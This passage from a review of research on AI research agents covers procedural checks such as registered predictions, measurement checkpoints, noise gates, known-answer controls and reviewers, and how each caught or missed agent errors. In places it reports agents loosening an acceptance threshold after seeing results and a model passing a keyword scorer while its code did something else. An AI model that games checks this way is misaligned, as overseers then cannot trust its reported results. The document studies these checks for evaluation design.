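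GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently the same model, failed the integrity check on 9 of the 15 papers it wrote for Lee and colleagues. The tasks and grading differed, but the contrast suggests that an agent can be very good at finding an error in someone else's paper and still leave errors in its own.

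## Trials of checks built into the procedure

A check built into the procedure runs while the agent can still repeat a faulty measurement, which may no longer be possible by the time an agent audits the finished paper. Earlier sections described several such checks, including a harness that ends a hopeless search, clearer wording of conditions, a monitor that recomputes totals, and written rules of evidence. Researchers have tried others, but only some of these trials compared the same agents with and without the check. The rest show what a check caught, but not how often the agents would have gone wrong without it.

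### Predictions registered before the test

*ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest comparisons. Its agents work out hidden features of a processor from how long small programs take to run on it. The check targets a common error in this work, settling on one explanation without making the comparison that would rule out the others.

Before a test runs, the agent has to list the possible explanations, the comparisons that would tell them apart, the result that each explanation predicts, and a numerical criterion for each comparison. Ordinary software stores this list and sends the plan back if explanations that imply different answers predict the same result. After the test, the software computes every listed comparison from the raw readings, one batch at a time. If a comparison is missing, it sends the test program back for repair. If the results still fit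 more than one answer or none of the explanations, it requires new measurements. The agent may write its report only when every comparison has a clear outcome and all the surviving explanations imply the same answer.

Suppose the agent in the build test plans to run build B ten times and then build A ten times. The software would reject this plan because B would have shorter times if B is faster, but also if the machine slows down as it warms up. If the agent alternated the builds, the two explanations would predict different results.

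Lyu and colleagues tested two arrangements of the same model on 16 questions about a commercial chip and 20 about a simulated processor, all with known answers, making five attempts at each question. In one arrangement, a single agent did everything. In the other, five agents divided the work into designing the test, reviewing the design, writing the program, diagnosing failures and analysing the results.

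| | Chip: correct | Simulator: correct | Program runs per attempt | Text processed per attempt (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 17.5% | 18.0% | 75 | 3.3 |
| Single agent with check | 22.5% | 25.0% | 48 | 2.9 |
| Five agents | 68.8% | 72.0% | 40 | 13.1 |
| Five agents with check | 81.3% | 83.0% | 23 | 12.9 |

With five agents, the check raised accuracy by 12.5 points on the chip (95% interval 6 to 21) and 11 points on the simulator (4 to 18). Failed attempts fell by about 40% on both. The agents also ran their programs far less often, and the amount of text they processed hardly changed, so the check seems to have kept them from repeating tests that couldn't settle the question.

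The check helped the single agent less, adding only 4 correct attempts out of 80 on the chip and 7 out of 100 on the simulator. This is probably because the check can reject weak evidence but can't design a better experiment, and the single agent seldom produced a good one. Dividing the work among five agents helped much more than the check, but required about four times as much text. Because all five roles changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much the reviewer contributed.

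Even with the check, 32 of the five agents' 180 attempts failed. The agents failed one question about the chip in all five attempts, and one about the simulator in four of five. The scores don't separate wrong answers from unresolved ones. Registration can't help if the agent never thinks of the true explanation, because the software only compares explanations the agent has listed. The researchers switched registration, recalculation and re-testing on and off together, so we don't know which mattered most.

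### A missing comparison

One question about the simulated processor illustrates how the check works. When a program reads memory in order, some processors prefetch, meaning they fetch the next block before the program requests it. The agents had to find out whether the simulated processor did this, and the correct answer was that it did not.

Under the plan, the program would read blocks of memory in order and then in shuffled order, and compare the times. It would also leave one block untouched and, after each kind of reading, test whether that block was already in the cache, the processor's small, fast memory. Prefetching should put the block there after the ordered reading but not after the shuffled one.

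The first version of the program made only the timing comparison. Ordered reading took 6.91 processor cycles per block and shuffled reading took 15.78. Prefetching would produce such a gap, but reading memory in order can also be faster for other reasons.

Without the check, the agents revised the program three times, changing the number of scans, the amount of data and the shuffle. The gap remained each time, and they concluded that the processor was prefetching. Their revisions confirmed that the gap was real, which nobody doubted, but did not test its cause. Similarly, if the machine in the build test always slowed down before A's turn, thirty more runs in the same order would not reveal that cause.

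With the check, the software reported that the test of the untouched block was missing, and the agents added it. The block was in the cache after ordered reading in 3 of 200 trials and after shuffled reading in 2 of 200. In a second batch, the counts were 2 and 3. The registered criterion allowed up to 10 in 200 (5%), so the agents correctly reported that they had detected no prefetching with the patterns they tested.

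### Checkpoints between measurements

A checkpoint is a condition that one measurement must meet before the next can start. It matters most when a bad measurement uses up something irreplaceable. For example, the instrument used by Ievlev and colleagues destroys each spot it measures. The rule described earlier requires their agent to assess each measurement before the next one starts.

One trial covered four thin films of tungsten oxide in a single session, and the agent was not told which film was which. Every measurement had to give 50 to 60 data points through the film. The plan was to use the same time for removing material between readings on all four films, but the second film gave 48 points, the third 66 and the fourth 45. Each time, the agent marked the measurement invalid, adjusted the removal time by a fixed formula and measured again at a spare spot. The formula multiplies the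 removal time by the ratio of measured points to target points. With a target of 55, for example, a result of 66 would lengthen the time by 20%.

The agent rejected two more measurements because of a fault in the ion source. The source faltered during one measurement, and the repeat gave signals about 30% too weak, so the agent stopped and called the operator, who realigned the source. In all, 30 of the 35 measurements passed. The last 6.7 hours of the 8.1-hour session ran without intervention at the instrument. The agent's corrections appear sound, because the rates of material removal it inferred matched a separate microscope measurement to about 1%.

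The researchers didn't repeat the session without checkpoints. They accept that a conventional program with the same criteria would have made most of the same decisions, and a script they wrote afterwards reproduced the agent's decisions from the saved data. The session is therefore better evidence for checking each measurement before starting the next than for having a language model do the checking.

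Ievlev and colleagues cite the source fault as their main reason for using an agent, because nobody had written a rule for that event. But the plan already had two rules that could apply. One allowed a single repeat before calling a person, and the other accepted a uniform change in signal strength if the ratios between signals were intact. A script might therefore have stopped or carried on, depending on which rule it applied. One fault in one session is also too little evidence to judge how well an agent handles unexpected events.

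In *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, Salva and Taguelmimt (2025) add checks before and after each step. Their agents test websites by following written instructions such as "click on ALL NEWS". Before each click, the software checks that the page has the necessary link or button. After the click, it checks that the page changed and that the agent reported success. If either check fails, the verdict is "inconclusive". The website fails the test only if a statement about the final page is false. The build test could make the same distinction, with the agent reporting "inconclusive" when the machine is busy instead of rejecting build B.

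Both checks have weaknesses. The first uses a fixed rule to test whether the page is ready, but if the rule rejects the page, a language model makes the final decision and can approve a page that the rule correctly rejected. The second partly relies on the agent's own report, because a click on the wrong link also changes the page.

### Permission to return no value

An agent that has to produce a number will sometimes produce one that the data don't support. The agent in *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* was allowed to refuse to give one. It analysed the light transmission spectra of 203 thin crystal films. For each film, a fixed script fits a straight line to part of the spectrum, and the slope measures the film's optical quality. The script accepts a fit only if it has at least eight points and an R² of at least 0.995. R² measures how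 closely the line follows the points, and 1 is a perfect fit.

The script produced a value for 183 films and failed on 20. When it failed, the agent could adjust a few settings of the fit and run the script again, up to three times, or return no value. The agent obtained values for 16 of the 20 films and returned none for the other 4. For one of those 4, the spectrum had several bends instead of the single clear edge of a usable spectrum, and no permitted adjustment gave a reliable fit. The script did all the calculation, so the agent couldn't simply make up a number.

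But in 13 of the 16 repairs, the agent relaxed the rule by lowering the required R². In 9 of those, it changed nothing else and set the new limit between 0.989 and 0.994. The instructions allowed this, and it may have been reasonable, because the agent could also check whether nearby fits gave similar values. In one repair where the agent moved the fitted region and kept the original limit, small further shifts gave values from 519 to 558, and it reported 519. Still, a limit that an agent may lower after seeing the result gives much less protection than a registered criterion. Lowering it is like accepting B at 2.8% in the build test because that is close to 3%.

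The agent also kept all 183 values the script had produced, so the study doesn't show whether it would notice a fit that passed the rule but was physically wrong. The researchers acknowledge this. They also had no independent true values, so they couldn't count wrong repairs or unnecessary refusals. A harder test would include spectra that have no valid answer but still pass the script.

### Noise gates

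A noise gate accepts an improvement only if it stands out from the noise. The gate in *AutoScientists* immediately accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations. For a smaller gain, it requires a second run, and both runs must beat the current best version's recorded score. This is meant to prevent a version that scored well by chance from becoming the standard for later comparisons.

For example, in the short benchmark from the section on statistics, build A's recorded time is 100 ms, and single runs have a standard deviation of 5 ms. The gate accepts build B immediately if its first run takes less than 90 ms. If that run takes between 90 and 100 ms, B has to take less than 100 ms on a second run.

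Suppose B is no faster than A and A's recorded time of 100 ms is exactly right. B's first run takes less than 90 ms about 2% of the time and between 90 and 100 ms about 48% of the time. Half of the second runs also take less than 100 ms, so the gate accepts B about 26% of the time. The table compares this with a rule that accepts any run faster than the record, and shows what happens if A's record came from an unusually fast run.

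| B's true gain | Accept any faster run | Noise gate, A's record accurate | Noise gate, A's record 5 ms too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 26% | 3% |
| 5 ms | 84% | 73% | 26% |
| 10 ms | 98% | 97% | 73% |

The gate roughly halves the rate of false acceptance, a much smaller reduction than one would expect from "two standard deviations". Most false acceptances come through the second run, because a worthless build has an even chance of beating an accurate record. If the agent tries ten worthless builds, it will accept at least one about 95% of the time. If A's record comes from a single ordinary run, the rate for one worthless build rises to about 34%, because that run may have been slow, and a slow run is easy to beat twice.

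In a long search, the version that holds the record usually set it partly by luck. The gate then rejects nearly all worthless builds, but also about three quarters of builds with a real gain of 5 ms. Running A again alongside B and comparing their averages would reduce both problems.

In one of the system's own searches, agents tried to reduce a language model's prediction error. They accepted 7 changes in 93 experiments, and the error fell from 0.9777 to 0.9730. The average step was about 0.0007, roughly the standard deviation of a single run. The whole improvement is nearly seven standard deviations, which luck alone would be unlikely to produce in 93 tries, but some of the steps may be worthless. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they didn't test the noise gate by itself.

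*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) uses a stricter gate for agents that develop control programs for spacecraft. The agent can run each configuration only once during its search. Software then re-runs the best few with new random seeds. It accepts a configuration only if the configuration's average beats the original program's by at least two standard deviations of a single run, with no safety violation in any run. If both averages came from five runs, a configuration no better than the original would pass less than 0.1% of the time. One with a real gain of one standard deviation would pass only about 6% of the time, so this gate suits a search for large gains.

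In one of the two problems, guiding a spacecraft to a meeting point, the accepted program beat the original by about 15 standard deviations. Almost any gate would have passed it, so the result doesn't show how well the gate handles doubtful cases. In a more informative follow-up check, the software undid each of the agent's nine changes in turn, and four seemed to make no difference. But undoing all four together made the program worse, so the software kept them. This shows that testing changes one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination.

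### Cheap estimates of the noise

A noise gate depends on a good estimate of the noise. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) shows how such an estimate can be wrong without anyone noticing. The benchmark compares ways of rewriting the tool descriptions that agents read before they use a tool, and scores each description mainly by how many tool calls the agent needs. A rewrite counts as a win if it cuts the number of calls by at least 10%.

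Huang first measured how often a description would "win" against an identical copy of itself. With the weaker of two models, this happened in 11.9% of comparisons. The copy also appeared at least 5% more expensive in 19.0% of comparisons. A method that changed nothing would therefore have seemed to help some tools and harm others.

An easier way to estimate the noise is to use the descriptions that end up unedited in any experiment, since their scores before and after can differ only by chance. This gave almost the same answer as the direct measurement for the weaker model, but for the stronger model it estimated a false-win rate of zero, compared with 9.2% from the direct measurement.

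The unedited descriptions were a biased sample because a method is more likely to rewrite a description when its results are erratic. In the stronger model's runs, only 11 of the 20 tools ever kept their original description. Their scores had an average standard deviation of 0.026 between runs, compared with 0.134 for the other nine. Huang had at first used the figures from the unedited descriptions and wrongly concluded that the stronger model was much less noisy.

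An agent could make the same mistake by estimating noise only from benchmarks that had never looked suspicious. If it estimated 1 ms when the true figure was 5 ms, the *AutoScientists* rule would immediately accept a worthless build that appeared just 2 ms faster. The rate of false acceptance would rise from 26% to about 42%, which is close to the rate with no gate at all.

*AutoScientists* also estimates its noise from a selected sample. It uses pairs of runs from candidates whose first gain was small enough to need a second run, and it may start with only three pairs. Even without this selection, an estimate from three pairs would be less than half the true noise about one time in seven. Huang recommends repeating the same run without changes and using all the results.

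### Cases with known answers

Comparing build A with itself is a known-negative control, and comparing it with a deliberately slowed copy is a known-positive control. An agent needs both, because a procedure that always returns "no difference" passes every known-negative control.

The agents of Lyu and colleagues used both kinds of control when they looked for prefetching on a second commercial chip. They first timed blocks known to be in the cache and blocks known not to be, and set the threshold at 153 cycles. In later batches, this threshold correctly identified more than 99.5% of the cached blocks and misclassified at most 0.01% of the others. The untouched block was then in the cache about 77% of the time after ordered reading and 4.4% after shuffled reading, so the agents reported prefetching. The known-positive control would have been just as useful if they had found no prefetching,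 because a faulty test could also miss a block that was in the cache.

Researchers also use such controls to check the software that scores agents. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ask agents to speed up 32 scientific programs. They scored each unmodified program against its own recorded time, and the measured speeds ranged from 0.923 to 1.017 times the original, so an unchanged program can look nearly 8% slower. A rule requiring a 3% speedup would have rejected all 32, but a false-positive rate as high as 9% could still produce that result by chance.

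On two of the tasks, they also planted eight programs that broke the rules, such as one that left out a required solution. The scorer rejected all eight and accepted every valid variant. Four of the eight had passed tests of the altered component and failed only when the whole application ran. A reference case should therefore go through the whole procedure. For example, a log with a known answer tests the parser, but not whether the benchmark ran the right build.

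Known answers can also show that a test isn't worth running. Huang wrote a correct description for each tool, which should let an agent finish in close to the minimum number of calls. On an earlier benchmark, agents with these descriptions completed only 51 of 60 tasks and needed more than three times the minimum number of calls. One automatic method scored better than the correct descriptions. Huang concluded from these results that the benchmark couldn't measure what it was supposed to, and did not use it to compare the methods.

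Repeating a measurement can reveal drift. Ievlev and colleagues ended their session by remeasuring the first film. The result was within 2.5% of the morning's, although the raw signal's strength had changed by 12%. An agent that compared raw signals from different times of day could have mistaken this drift for a difference between films.

No study isolates how much these controls reduce agents' errors. Such a study would give two groups of agents the same task and require only one group to run known cases through its procedure before reporting. The nearest evidence is the test of calibration plots described earlier, where labelled examples greatly improved the stronger models' diagnoses but made some weaker models' diagnoses worse. However, those examples taught the models what to look for rather than testing a procedure the models had built themselves.

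### Reviewers and self-review

An agent can review its own work, or another agent can review it. Either reviewer may have only the finished answer and the reasoning behind it, or may get new evidence, such as a fresh measurement or the raw data.

Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tested reviews at two points in a task. Agents had to prepare raw data that contained hidden hazards, such as unconverted units or a source that covered only part of the period. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 plan its work using explicit questions about hazards, carry out the plan, verify the result and try again if it found a problem. The share of hazards the model mentioned rose from about 0.74 to 0.90, and its average score rose by about a quarter.

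Most of this gain came from the questions at the planning stage and more reliable answer formatting, and only about 6% came from the retry after self-criticism. Planning questions can change which parts of the data an agent inspects, while a review at the end mostly covers data the agent has already seen.

Software scored hazards by looking for keywords in the agent's answer, so an agent could get credit for mentioning a hazard without handling it correctly. In one run, another model repeated terms from the documentation while its code did something else. The score also counts only hazards that were present, so needless warnings wouldn't lower it.

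Criticism from other agents seemed to help in *AutoScientists*, where agents comment on one another's proposals before anyone runs them. Without these comments, results were worse on all four tasks tested. On one, predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins in blood, the correlation with the true values fell from 0.873 to 0.714. But removing the comments also stopped the agents from telling one another about experiments that had nearly worked, so the results could have worsened because the agents lost the criticism, that evidence or both. Each figure also comes from a single run.

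Huang separated the two by keeping the reviewer the same and changing only how much it could read. The reviewer, a model, rewrote tool descriptions after reading records of agents using the tools. Its rewrites removed 14% of the avoidable cost with one record per tool, 25% with three, and 34% with all 172 records, which was 20 points more than with one per tool (95% interval 4 to 40). A different method that saw only the tool's formal definition removed 1%, about what chance would produce. Rewriting instructions and checking a verdict both depend on finding a mistake that the original text doesn't reveal, though they are different tasks.

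The same experiments suggest that a reviewer shouldn't check only the sessions with visible signs of failure. With the weaker model, 54% of wrong answers came without an error, a refusal or a repeated call. Huang compared two ways of choosing sessions to review. One picked those with an error or a repeated call, and the other picked those with a refusal or a low score from a language model that hadn't seen the correct answers. Both led to similar improvements, between 11% and 14%. The improvement reached 58% when the reviewer was told which of the agents' answers were right and could rewrite over several rounds, but reviewers seldom have that information in real work.

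A check can also use up evidence that would have been more useful elsewhere. In one version, Huang held back 30% of the practice tasks to test each rewritten description before accepting it. The reviewer then had fewer records to read, and the improvement fell from 34% to 26%. The build test has a similar trade-off if the number of runs is fixed, because each run the agent uses to compare A with itself leaves one fewer for comparing A with B.

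Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee that one of them will look for what is missing. In the prefetching case, one agent reviewed the plan, another diagnosed the program three times and a third analysed the results. All three used the same model, and none acted on the fact that half of the plan had never run. The software that compared the readings with the registered list found the gap after the first run.
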